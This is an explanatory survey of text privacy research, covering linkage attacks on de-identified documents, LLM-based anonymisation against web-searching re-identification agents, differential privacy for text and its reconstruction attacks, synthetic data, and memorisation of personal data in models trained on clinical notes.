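An attacker may also search for the exact wording. Suppose "relapse of myasthenia gravis" occurs in only one of a hospital's 5,000 original notes. A clerk who can search those notes looks up the phrase from the de-identified version and finds Edith Parnell's full record. This harms her if the de-identified copy contains information that the original lacks, such as a label a researcher added.

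*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes a program that removes such phrases. It first indexes every phrase of up to eight words in the original collection, recording which documents contain it. It then flags the phrases in a de-identified text that occur in fewer than *k* originals. With *k* = 2, these are the phrases found in only one original. The program also checks combinations of up to three phrases. For example, "double vision" might occur in 40 notes and "harbour" in 25, but only Parnell's note might contain both. A language model rewords the flagged phrases, or inserts a placeholder if it can't, and the program checks the result again.

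In an index of 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases occurred in only one judgment. The researchers rewrote 252 of these judgments in several ways and counted how many phrases that led back to the original remained.

| Method | Single phrases left | Left when combinations count |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewords the whole text, with no list | 59.7% | 69.5% |
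| Program swaps in synonyms | 34.8% | 61.5% |
| Model rewords flagged single phrases | 0.1% | 43.2% |
| Model rewords flagged phrases and combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The full method took less than a minute per judgment on one graphics processor. It hardly changed the meaning, with a similarity of 0.96 to the text before rewriting. On Wikipedia biographies, the similarity fell to 0.73 because many of the rare phrases were names and specific facts, which are hard to reword.

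The defence stops only attackers who search for exact words. When Lison and Anderson compared the embeddings of the rewritten texts with those of all the originals, the correct original ranked first in the vast majority of cases, even after many rounds of rewriting. In the court judgments, they had to remove about half of the words to prevent this. They consider the attack less pressing because it requires the full originals, but it remains a risk from the hospital's own staff, who have them, and from a thief who copies its files.

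### Rewriting against attackers that search the web

None of the rewriting tests above involved an attacker who could look things up. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested several defences on 53 of the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published. They chose these 53 because an earlier attack had linked each to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Re-identification rates would be much lower across all 1,250.

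The study's own method, AURA, is meant to address the fact that a fixed list of eight attributes leaves out much of what identifies a scientist, such as a research area or an unusual set of software. AURA first has an agent with web access try to identify the speaker from the original transcript, then extends the list with the kinds of detail that helped the agent. It runs the loop of Staab and colleagues with the longer list and notes which phrases the loop changed. Finally, it writes four alternative sets of replacements for only those phrases in the original transcript and keeps the set that leaks least, choosing the more useful one if there is a tie.

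AURA's instructions give examples of how specific a rewrite should be. A person who teaches cooking for a local Italian supermarket chain should be described as someone who works in food education and catering. "Works in a service industry" is too vague.

To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues paired facts about each speaker with facts about how the speaker used AI. A pair counted as preserved only if a reader could still recover both facts. Three attackers then searched the web for the speakers:

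| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini-3-Flash | Fact pairs preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One request to GPT-4.1, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One request to GPT-4.1, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
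| AURA with the longer list | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

Asking a chatbot once to anonymise an interview left between a fifth and three fifths of the speakers identifiable. Detailed instructions protected speakers less than short ones because they also required the model to preserve more. When both methods used the same eight attributes, AURA did no better on average than adversarial anonymisation, so most of AURA's extra protection comes from its longer list of attributes.

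The lost usefulness was mostly information about the speakers. After adversarial anonymisation, a reader could recover 95.9% of the facts about how people used AI, but only 67.4% of the facts about who they were. In an illustrative example from the study, adversarial anonymisation turned a caterer who teaches cooking into someone who works "in services", while AURA kept the catering and the cooking. A study of what people in general think of AI would lose little from either method, but a study comparing caterers with physicists would lose a lot.

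With only 53 transcripts, the differences between the best methods are uncertain, but the advantage of rewriting over masking is much clearer. Even when an attacker identified nobody, the true identification rate could be as high as 6.7%. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the ranges for adversarial anonymisation and the best version of AURA overlap, although AURA with the longer list did better against all three attackers.

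The rewriters also introduced errors. Human raters found false information in 13.1% of AURA's rewritten passages, although AURA instructs the model to generalise and not to invent anything. In a smaller test with 16 passages per method, they found it in 18.8% of passages after adversarial anonymisation and in half of those GPT-4.1 rewrote with the short instructions. A researcher who quotes a rewritten interview may therefore quote something the speaker never meant.

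### Later attackers

A rewriting loop that stops when its simulated attacker fails protects against that attacker. A real attacker may have a better model, or may be a colleague who remembers the night the speaker missed the train. Staab and colleagues argue that better models also help defenders, since larger models in the same family removed clues better and preserved more of the text. This helps with unpublished texts, but once a text is public, its owner can't rewrite the copies that others have downloaded, and attackers can keep trying newer models on them. Li and colleagues recommend testing a text against several attackers before release and telling participants about the remaining risk. None of these methods sets a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn, as rewriting with differential privacy tries to do.

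### Sending the raw text to a remote model

Several of the best results above depend on GPT-4 or a similar model that runs on another company's computers. To protect a note this way, a hospital must first send the company the unprotected note, which Duan and colleagues call a privacy paradox. The hospital could instead run a model itself. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters came close to GPT-4, but it needs expensive hardware.

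Smaller models tend to delete too much. When Duan and colleagues ran adversarial anonymisation on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rewritten posts scored 3.5 out of 10 for preserved meaning. They trace this partly to the simulated attacker, which invents clues that aren't there, so the rewriter removes harmless text. They added a third role, an arbitrator, which rates how well the text supports each guess and discards the weak ones, a task that is easier for a small model than guessing. The score for meaning rose to 7.1, while the attacker's accuracy rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. Measured against human judgements, the arbitrator wrongly dismissed 4.5% of the real clues when it ran on Llama and 14.3% on a Qwen model of similar size.

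Another option is to train a small model to do the rewriting. Frikha and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, on IncogniText's rewrites. Training lowered the attacker's accuracy on the model's output from 40.8% to 18.1%. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single small model to rewrite a text, attack the result and judge whether the meaning has survived, so the raw text never has to leave the owner's machine.

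AURA also works with open models that an owner could run locally, and these did about as well as GPT-4.1. But its first step sends a search company queries based on the original transcript, and a query specific enough to find the speaker reveals what the owner wanted to hide. An owner who can't accept that has to extend the list by hand.

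## What does differential privacy guarantee when it is applied to text?

Differential privacy, unlike the rewriting loops above, limits how much any attacker can learn about one record from an output, whatever model or outside knowledge they have. The data owner adds random noise and sets how strict the limit is with a number called epsilon (ε). Researchers introduced it in 2006 for database queries, such as how many patients have asthma, and it fits text much less well.

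### The inequality

Let M be a program that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718. Suppose D contains Edith Parnell's record and D′ doesn't. Whatever M produces, its probability with her record is at most e^ε times its probability without it, and the reverse also holds. The factor is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so a smaller ε protects her better.

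A survey technique from 1965 shows how noise achieves this. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes on heads and no on tails. They therefore say yes three quarters of the time if their true answer is yes and one quarter of the time if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The same factor limits how much an output can shift an attacker's belief. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Parnell's record is in the dataset, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, no output can raise the odds above 2.7 to 99, or a 2.7% chance. With ε = 10, the limit is 22,026 to 99, or a chance of more than 99%. A system with ε = 10 may still protect people well in practice, but the mathematical guarantee is too weak to ensure it.

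If an owner releases several outputs about the same record, their ε values add up, so researchers call ε a privacy budget. Processing an output further without the original data never weakens the guarantee. Many methods use a looser version of the guarantee that adds a tiny failure probability, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

### A word, a document or a person

In a table with one row per patient, each row is a record, but the owner of a text collection has to choose the unit of protection, and the same ε gives very different protection depending on that choice. If the unit is a word, the output hides whether one word in Parnell's note was "pilot" or "teacher", but the other words may still identify her. If the unit is a document, the output hides whether a given note was in the collection. A document-level guarantee protects a patient with ten notes much less than ε suggests,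 because removing all ten takes ten steps, each of which can multiply the probability of a given output by e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 per note therefore becomes ε = 10 for the patient.

Protecting everything a person wrote is the strongest choice. *Element Level Differential Privacy*, a 2019 paper, points out that this prevents an attacker from distinguishing someone who sends hundreds of emails a day from someone who has never typed a word. The paper says this may be too strong and proposes an intermediate unit, which hides whether a user ever used a particular word, no matter how often they used it. Even a guarantee for all of Parnell's own notes would not cover her brother's notes if his doctor wrote in them that his sister has myasthenia gravis.

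The owner must also decide where to add the noise. In the central version, a trusted party holds all the records and adds noise to a result computed from them. In the local version, each document gets its own noise before it leaves its owner, and every possible input counts as a neighbour of every other. With ε = 1, the released version of Parnell's note would then be at most about 2.7 times as likely to be produced from her note as from any other document, even one on an unrelated subject.

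This makes the result much less accurate. If 5,000 people answer a yes-or-no question with the coin method, the estimated number of yeses is typically off by about 60. A trusted party who counts the true answers and adds noise with the same ε is typically off by about 1.

### Replacing words with their neighbours

Full local privacy requires that any word can turn into any other with nearly the same probability, which would destroy the text's meaning. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this requirement with an idea from location privacy. A phone that reports a slightly wrong position can hide which street its owner is on without hiding the country. Similarly, the paper's method hides a word among words with similar meanings.

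The program looks up the word's embedding, adds a random vector z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε × length of z), and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. In a toy example, the embeddings are *nurse* = (1, 2, 2), *doctor* = (2, 2, 1) and *anchor* = (2, −2, 1). If the noise added to *nurse* is (0.9, −0.3, −0.8), the sum is (1.9, 1.7, 1.2). This is 0.4 from *doctor*, 1.2 from *nurse* and 3.7 from *anchor*, so the program outputs "doctor".

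For any two words w and w′ and any output y, the guarantee is

Pr[M(w) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr[M(w′) = y]

where d is the straight-line distance between the embeddings. It follows from the triangle inequality. Moving the starting point from w to w′ changes the length of the noise needed to reach any given point by at most d(w, w′), so it changes the density by at most the factor shown. In the toy example with ε = 1, *nurse* and *doctor* are 1.4 apart and the factor is 4. For *nurse* and *anchor*, 4.2 apart, it is 70.

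The ε in this formula can be interpreted only if the distances between words are known. Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim a guarantee in the classical sense. In n dimensions the noise has an average length of n/ε, so with 300 dimensions and ε = 10 it is 30. Neighbouring words usually lie much closer together than that. For two words 5 apart, the average noise is six times the distance between them, but the guarantee allows their output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

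Both figures are misleading. In 300 dimensions, nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the line between the two words. The component along that line is typically 30/√300, or about 1.7. It has to exceed 2.5 for the noisy vector to land closer to the second word than to the first, which happens about 7% of the time. Words still change often because they have many neighbours. The factor e^50 requires noise that points exactly away from the second word. For a typical draw, the noisy vector is only about 65 times as likely to come from the true word as from the other.

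But a guarantee also has to cover bad draws of the noise. To reduce the worst-case factor for these two words to 2.7, the owner would need ε = 0.2. The noise would then average 1,500 in length, and the output would be practically unrelated to the input.

Feyisetan and colleagues suggest choosing ε by running the program 1,000 times on a word and counting how often it comes out unchanged. With enough noise that words came out unchanged about 50 times in 1,000, "hockey" became "futsal" or "baseballer". With less noise, so that words came out unchanged about 300 times, it became "nhl" or stayed "hockey".

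A simulated auditor tried to work out whose search queries had been used to train a system. With 300-dimensional vectors, the auditor did no better than chance up to ε = 23 and was right 75% of the time at ε = 52. Training a film review classifier on perturbed text reduced its accuracy by less than 2%, while performance fell most on question answering.

### What survives the noise

The privacy tests covered only single words and search queries. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) examines longer texts. One problem is that the epsilons add up. If a method uses ε = 1 for each word, the total for the 22-word sentence "Mrs Edith Parnell, 61, harbour pilot at Port Ellery…" is 22, and e^22 is about 3.6 billion. In the distance-scaled version, ε stays the same for longer texts, but the guarantee still weakens because the distance between two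 texts is the sum of the distances between their words.

A program that adds noise to each word's embedding outputs exactly as many words as it receives. A 22-word output can therefore have a positive probability for a 22-word note but has zero probability for a 30-word note, and no finite ε allows that difference. The guarantee therefore covers only texts of equal length. Words without an embedding cause a similar problem. The program can't add noise to them, leaving them in place breaks the guarantee, and deleting them changes the length. In a hospital note, many of these words would be rare surnames and record numbers.

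Replacing each word separately damages grammar but preserves sentence structure. At ε = 8, 17.3% of replacements changed the part of speech, for example from noun to adjective, and at ε = 10, 7.8% did. Long sentences full of subordinate clauses keep that structure, which alone can be enough to identify an author.

Mattern and colleagues tested this on reviews by ten prolific IMDb users. They trained one classifier to recognise the author and another to tell positive from negative reviews, both on text that had gone through the same noise. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect:

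| ε per word | Author recognised | Sentiment recognised |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

At every setting, the reviews lost a larger share of their usefulness than of their power to identify the author. An attacker trained only on the original reviews did far worse, scoring 0.28 at ε = 10. But the method is public, so a real attacker can apply it to their own training texts.

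### Smaller sets of replacements, and attacks on them

SanText (2021) and CusText (2023) address the garbled output by drawing each replacement from a list of candidate words instead of adding noise to a vector. Candidates more similar to the original word are more likely to be chosen, and ε controls how steeply the probability rises with similarity. CusText gives each word a small set of similar words as candidates. SanText+, an improved version of SanText, uses word frequencies to identify the most sensitive words and concentrates on those.

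Limiting each word's possible replacements to a shorter list keeps the text more readable but weakens the guarantee. If "myasthenia" can only be replaced by one of 20 neurological terms, any of those terms in the output reveals that the original was a neurological term.

An attacker can also combine three sources of information, as Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out. Let y be a replacement, x a possible original and c the sanitised words around it. The best guess is the x with the highest value of

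Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) × Pr(c | x, y)

The first factor is public because anyone can run the method. The second is how common x is, which the attacker estimates from similar texts. The third is how well x fits the context, which a trained BERT model estimates. If "double vision" and "relapse" remain in Parnell's note, "myasthenia" fits better than "migraine".

After learning from 1,000 similar sentences, Tong and colleagues recovered 50.3% of the words that CusText+ had replaced in a set of film-review sentences at ε = 4. They still recovered 47.0% when they left out context and used only the first two factors. Context therefore added little at this setting, and the small candidate sets account for most of the leak.

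Large language models can also try to restore the original text without special training. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, gave chatbots a few pairs of original and perturbed text and asked them to restore other perturbed texts. At ε = 12, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 94.0% and GPT-4o 91.2% on one public dataset. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the originals in training, so the results are weak evidence about unpublished hospital notes. Perturbation can also leave personal details in the text. In the paper's own example, a man's introduction of himself, perturbed at ε = 8, still contained "i'm tony has i live in taichung, taiwan".

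Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, fixed one total budget for every document in a dataset and divided it among the words. This makes the guarantee equal across documents, but long texts get more noise per word than short ones. They then had language models restore the perturbed texts. On Yelp reviews by ten authors, with an attacker who trained on perturbed text, the results were:

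| Method | ε per word | ε per average review | Author identified | After GPT-4o-mini restored the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 95.0% | – |
| Noise on embeddings | 1 | 208 | 73.5% | 25.6% |
| Noise on embeddings | 10 | 2,086 | 76.0% | 50.6% |
| Noise on embeddings | 20 | 4,172 | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| SanText+ | 1 | 208 | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| SanText+ | 3 | 625 | 82.6% | 72.3% |

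Restoring the text made authors harder to identify, probably because the model replaced what remained of their style with its own. But on Enron emails, restoration made authors easier to identify when the attacker had trained on unprotected emails. With embedding noise at ε = 10, it raised the identification rate from 11.9% to 23.1%. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which still holds for the restored text but rules out almost no attacks when the budget is in the hundreds or thousands.

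Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend that owners do the restoring themselves before release and then test the result.

The text also lost more of its usefulness than the Yelp results suggest. Accuracy in telling positive Yelp reviews from negative ones fell only from 95.7% to about 93%, but labeling every review positive is about as accurate. Accuracy in sorting posts from a mental-health forum by condition (such as depression or anxiety) fell from 71.8% to 63.4% with embedding noise at ε = 1 per word, and to 68.5% at ε = 20.

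### Rewriting a whole document

A program that rewrites a whole text at once can change the text's length and sentence structure. ADePT, which Amazon researchers published in 2021, was an early attempt. One network compresses the text into a vector, the program limits the vector's length to at most C and adds noise, and a second network writes a new text from the noisy vector.

Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, proved that ADePT was not differentially private as described, because it added too little noise. The noise must be scaled to the sensitivity, which is the largest distance between the vectors of any two inputs. For the type of noise ADePT used, that distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. ADePT instead used the straight-line distance, which is at most 2C because each vector's length is limited to C. For example, (2C/3,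 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) are both within the length limit, but their differences add up to 8C/3. For vectors of n numbers, the maximum is 2C√n.

For vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers, the sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times what the paper stated, so a claimed ε of 1 can actually be as high as 32. In Habernal's simulation, almost no pair of vectors met the claimed limit, even with only 32 numbers per vector. Adding more noise or shortening the vectors differently would fix the proof but make the rewritten text less useful.

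DP-BART uses the same approach with a stronger language model. Igamberdiev (2023), in *Differentially Private Methods in Natural Language Processing*, limits each number in the vector separately and removes those the model can do without, which greatly reduces the noise required. He still finds that the local setting, in which any two texts are neighbours, requires heavy distortion.

DP-Prompt uses a language model to paraphrase the text and randomizes the model's choice of words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. DP-Prompt limits the scores to a range of width b, divides them by a temperature T and draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Each generated token adds 2b/T to the total ε.

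Small budgets produce nonsense because, under this formula, the best token can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as any other. With ε = 10 per token, that limit is about 148, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the best one has at most a 0.3% chance of being chosen. Raising that chance to 50% takes about ε = 22 per token, or more than 430 for a 20-token rewrite.

In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six rewriters on a short message whose author says that something helped and asks the reader not to pass on a name or email address. One rewriter, DP-MLM, chooses a replacement for each word using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it.

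| Rewriter | Output at ε = 1,000 | Output at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ADePT | unrelated words | "more growing app" |
| DP-BART | unrelated text | nothing |
| DP-Prompt | the original, almost word for word | unrelated words |
| DP-MLM | "I ve only considered it once and it acted!", then unrelated words | "only surprised it once and it", among unrelated words |
| DP-ST | "I have used it." | "I am being used by Asos." |

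The sixth was the paraphraser that Mattern and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to word noise. It works like DP-Prompt. In their own tests it looked much better than word noise, with scores of 0.62 to 0.66 for recognising authors and 0.40 to 0.43 for recognising sentiment. Their proof requires token scores to be limited to between 0 and 1. With that limit, the most likely token at a temperature of 20 would be only 1.05 times as likely as any other. But the output at that temperature was fluent, so their experiment probably did not apply the limit. Li and colleagues got "foggy skies violence" from the same method at ε = 1,000.

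To compare rewriters on equal terms, Li and colleagues measure how often an attacker can pick the true original out of a set of candidates. If a rewriter satisfies the guarantee, an attacker with k equally likely candidates can't be right more often than

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

The formula also gives a lower bound on ε from an attacker's accuracy. If an attacker chooses correctly between two texts 90% of the time, the real ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. One audit found that rewriters with similar stated epsilons differ widely in how well an attacker can tell texts apart.

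The formula also limits how useful any such rewriter can be. Suppose a researcher needs to identify which of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses a patient has from a rewritten note, and to be right 90% of the time. Any rewriter that allows this needs an ε of at least 9.1, because the guarantee limits what any reader can infer from the note, whether researcher or attacker.

The owner of a text can try to allocate a limited privacy budget to the parts where it matters most. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, published in May 2026, compares ways of dividing a text and distributing one budget among its parts.

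### Synthetic text

For research on patients in general, the hospital can generate new notes that resemble the collection as a whole instead of releasing a version of each note. It can then use central differential privacy, which requires much less noise because the output has to hide only one note's contribution among thousands.

One approach trains a language model on the private notes, limiting each note's effect on every update and adding noise, and then has the model write new notes. Another leaves the model unchanged. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) put private texts into the model's prompt and add the protection when the model chooses each next token. Tokens that the model could have predicted without the private texts use none of the privacy budget, which helps most with structured data. The guarantee covers only the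 generated text.

Private Evolution needs no access to the model's insides. It began as a method for images in 2023, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, from 2024, adapted it to text. A hospital would use it like this:

1. A language model writes an initial set of invented notes without seeing any real ones.
2. Each real note votes for the invented note whose embedding is closest to its own.
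3. The program adds noise to the vote counts.
4. It draws a new set of invented notes, favouring those with the most votes.
5. The language model varies them. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide from 2025, it either rephrases a note or fills in words that the program has blanked out.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 several times.

Suppose 5,000 real notes vote on invented ones. An invented note about a broken ankle gets 40 votes, and another, about a woman who pilots ships and has a muscle disease, gets one, from Parnell's note. Changing one real note can move one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each. In a simple version with ε = 1 per round, the program adds noise with an average size of 2 to every count. This hides Parnell's single vote but leaves the 40 votes clearly visible. Ten rounds give a total ε of 10.

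The language model receives only invented notes, so if the hospital computes the embeddings itself, it can use a powerful remote model without sending any real notes to the company that runs it.

It is harder to tell whether synthetic text teaches a model anything new. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContinuousBench* that earlier tests could not show this. Those tests often used tasks that language models can already do, such as classifying film reviews. Many also used a strong model to write the synthetic data and a weaker one to learn from it, so the weaker model may have learned from the stronger one instead of from the private data.

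Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses facts that the model cannot have learned beforehand. One set of texts describes invented creatures, such as Boreling, an ice type, and the other consists of news articles published after the model was trained. The benchmark tests only facts that appear in around 200 or more separate records, because a private method should be able to pass these on. The same model writes the synthetic texts and learns from them.

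Synthetic text made without differential privacy passed on a substantial part of the knowledge, but the best private methods generally failed to do so, even at ε = 100. A model trained on text from Private Evolution did no better than random guessing, probably because the votes can only select among texts that the generating model has written. If that model has no knowledge of Boreling, it is very unlikely to write that Boreling is an ice type. A hospital could therefore use this method to get realistic notes about common illnesses, but probably not notes about a new side effect that 300 of its patients have reported.

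*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, from October 2026, also puts more blame on the way Private Evolution generates text than on the noise. It proposes averaging the embeddings of many private texts, adding noise to the average and using a diffusion model to turn the result back into text. If every embedding has length 1, replacing one note in a group of 200 moves the average by at most 2/200, or 0.01, so a little noise can hide the change. If the group contained only Parnell's note, replacing it could move the average by 2, and the noise needed to hide that would leave nothing of her note to decode.

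## Does a model trained on de-identified text still leak personal data?

A hospital that doesn't want to publish its notes can train a language model on them and share the model. It would normally de-identify the notes first, because a model can memorise parts of its training text. Any identifier that the software misses stays in that text, where the model can memorise it.

### How a missed name gets into a model

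A text generator learns by predicting each next token of a passage. Much of what it learns is general, such as that the name of an illness often follows "relapse of". But no general pattern predicts that 448213 follows "Parnell, record", so the model can get better at that prediction only by memorizing the sequence.

Repetition makes leaks more likely, and clinical notes are repetitive because doctors copy text from one note into the next. If the de-identification software misses Edith Parnell's name in a copied paragraph, the name may appear ten times in the training data. The hospital can correct the notes once someone spots the error, but it can't search the model's parameters for a name and delete it. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model, but that doesn't fix copies other people have downloaded.

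In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, then had each model generate about 4 million tokens without a prompt. Personal details that occurred twice as often in the training text appeared about twice as often in the output, and some that had occurred only once also appeared. On the court cases, a model with 774 million parameters reproduced 23% of the personal details, compared with 9% for a model with 124 million.

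Scrubbing, or removing identifiers from the training text, is the usual first defence because a model can't memorise a name it was never trained on. It also works with any model, and people can check the scrubbed text by reading it.

### Models trained on notes with names

Researchers have trained models on notes that contain names to find out what scrubbing prevents. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records. They replaced the removed names with invented ones, trained BERT on the notes, and tried to recover the illnesses of the 27,906 patients whose names appeared.

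The simplest attack was to give BERT a sentence such as "Mr [name] is a patient with [blank]" and score how well each possible condition fit the blank. The results are measured by AUC, which here is the chance that a condition the patient has scores higher than one the patient doesn't have. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attack reached 0.61 on the patients' billing codes, while ranking conditions by how common they were reached 0.93. Putting the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes left the attack's result almost unchanged.

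A second attack trained a small classifier on BERT's embeddings. It scored 0.917 given the name and the condition, and 0.932 given the condition alone, so the name added nothing. A third attack had BERT generate text. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT model that was not trained on the notes. Lehman and colleagues consider this inconclusive, since the model may only have learned which illnesses are common in intensive care.

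These results are good evidence that simple attacks on BERT don't link patients to illnesses, but weak evidence about other models. BERT learns to fill in blanks, whereas chatbots are built on models that learn to continue a text, and an attacker can exploit that by supplying the beginning. Names also appeared in only 10.2% of the notes. Lehman and colleagues advised releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

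A test with a newer kind of model had very different results. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a text generator, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it to write a note about a given patient and varied what the attacker knew.

An attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children learned almost nothing. About 4.8% of the generated text copied the patient's notes, and the average AUC for six sensitive diagnoses was 0.53. When the attacker knew what an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For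 similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the average AUC across the six diagnoses was 0.22 lower, so the model was drawing on the notes themselves, not only on what the prompt implied.

The figures overstate the harm in some ways. About 36% of the memorised tokens were standard phrases such as lists of normal findings. The AUCs cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, and the researchers had selected patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They also tested the model without further training it as a chatbot, and that training might suppress such copying.

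Safe Harbor removes most of the details in the appointment prompt, so de-identifying the notes would probably have blocked this attack. Ronaghi and colleagues leave that test to future work, and they warn that occupations, family relationships and long medical histories can still identify patients.

### What scrubbing removes and what it costs

Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with differential privacy, which here adds noise during training. They used the court cases and the 774-million-parameter model, and tried several attacks. In the first, the attacker generates text and collects any personal details that appear. In another, the attacker tries to recover a masked detail in a sentence, either unaided or from a list of 100 candidates. The researchers also tested membership inference on single sentences.

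| Training | Details extracted | Masked detail recovered | Correct choice from 100 | Membership AUC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 23% | 18% | 70% | 0.96 | 9 |
| Original text with noise (ε = 8) | 3% | 1% | 8% | 0.5 | 14 |
| Scrubbed text | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.82 | 16 |
| Scrubbed text with noise | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.5 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts new text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens for each prediction. Scrubbing therefore made predictions noticeably worse, but much of the decline was in predicting the identifiers themselves. When the researchers masked the personal details that the unprotected model generated, its perplexity also rose to 14.

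The zeros for scrubbed text probably understate leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used the same detection software to scrub the training text and to count leaks. If the software missed an unusual surname in the court cases, it would probably miss it again in the model's output, and the leak would not be counted. The researchers therefore conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage, since no detector finds everything.

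Adding noise during training still left about 3% of the personal details extractable, probably because its guarantee covers one record and the same name or address often occurs in many. No detail that occurred only once was extracted from the models trained with noise. Scrubbing and noise therefore complement each other, because scrubbing removes the names a detector can find, however often they occur, and noise protects rare details the detector misses.

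### Memorised text without a name in it

The membership result for scrubbed text, 0.82, shows that a model still learns specific sentences after names are removed. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) observed this more directly in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They prompted Me-LLaMA, a medical model whose training data included the de-identified MIMIC-III notes, with the first 50 tokens of a text from that collection. By their measure, which is based on runs of 30 identical tokens, 15.3% of the continuation was memorised, compared with 0.1% for the general model Llama 2. Me-LLaMA was the larger model, which may explain part of the difference.

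Researchers trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. The models reproduced 3,192 identifiers of the kind that US law protects. Human reviewers also found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive content, such as family relationships and treatment details, in 200 outputs. De-identifying the records to the legal standard would have left much of this other content in place. Later training on new tasks doesn't reliably remove memorised data either, since up to 87% of what medical models had memorised survived it.

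A model trained on Parnell's stripped note could therefore output "harbour pilot" and "myasthenia gravis" together, exposing her just as the note would.

However, some apparent leaks don't come from memorization. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, point out that a prompt often contains most of the answer. If it includes the name Joan Tillery, a model can guess "joan.tillery@" without having seen the address. The researchers measured this overlap as the length of the longest string of characters that the prompt and the personal detail share, divided by the length of the detail. For example, if the prompt contains the fax number 5550142 and the phone number is 5550143, the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86.

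One study tested three multilingual models in 32 languages on web pages from the models' training data. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap for these successes was 0.90 for email addresses and 0.85 for phone numbers. With little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero.

This is a fair objection to many earlier tests, but it doesn't contradict the results on hospital notes. The multilingual models learned from an enormous web collection, in which any one phone number is a tiny part. A hospital is more likely to train a model repeatedly on a small collection full of copied paragraphs. Ronaghi and colleagues also included a comparison group of patients outside the training data, which rules out hints in the prompt as the main explanation.

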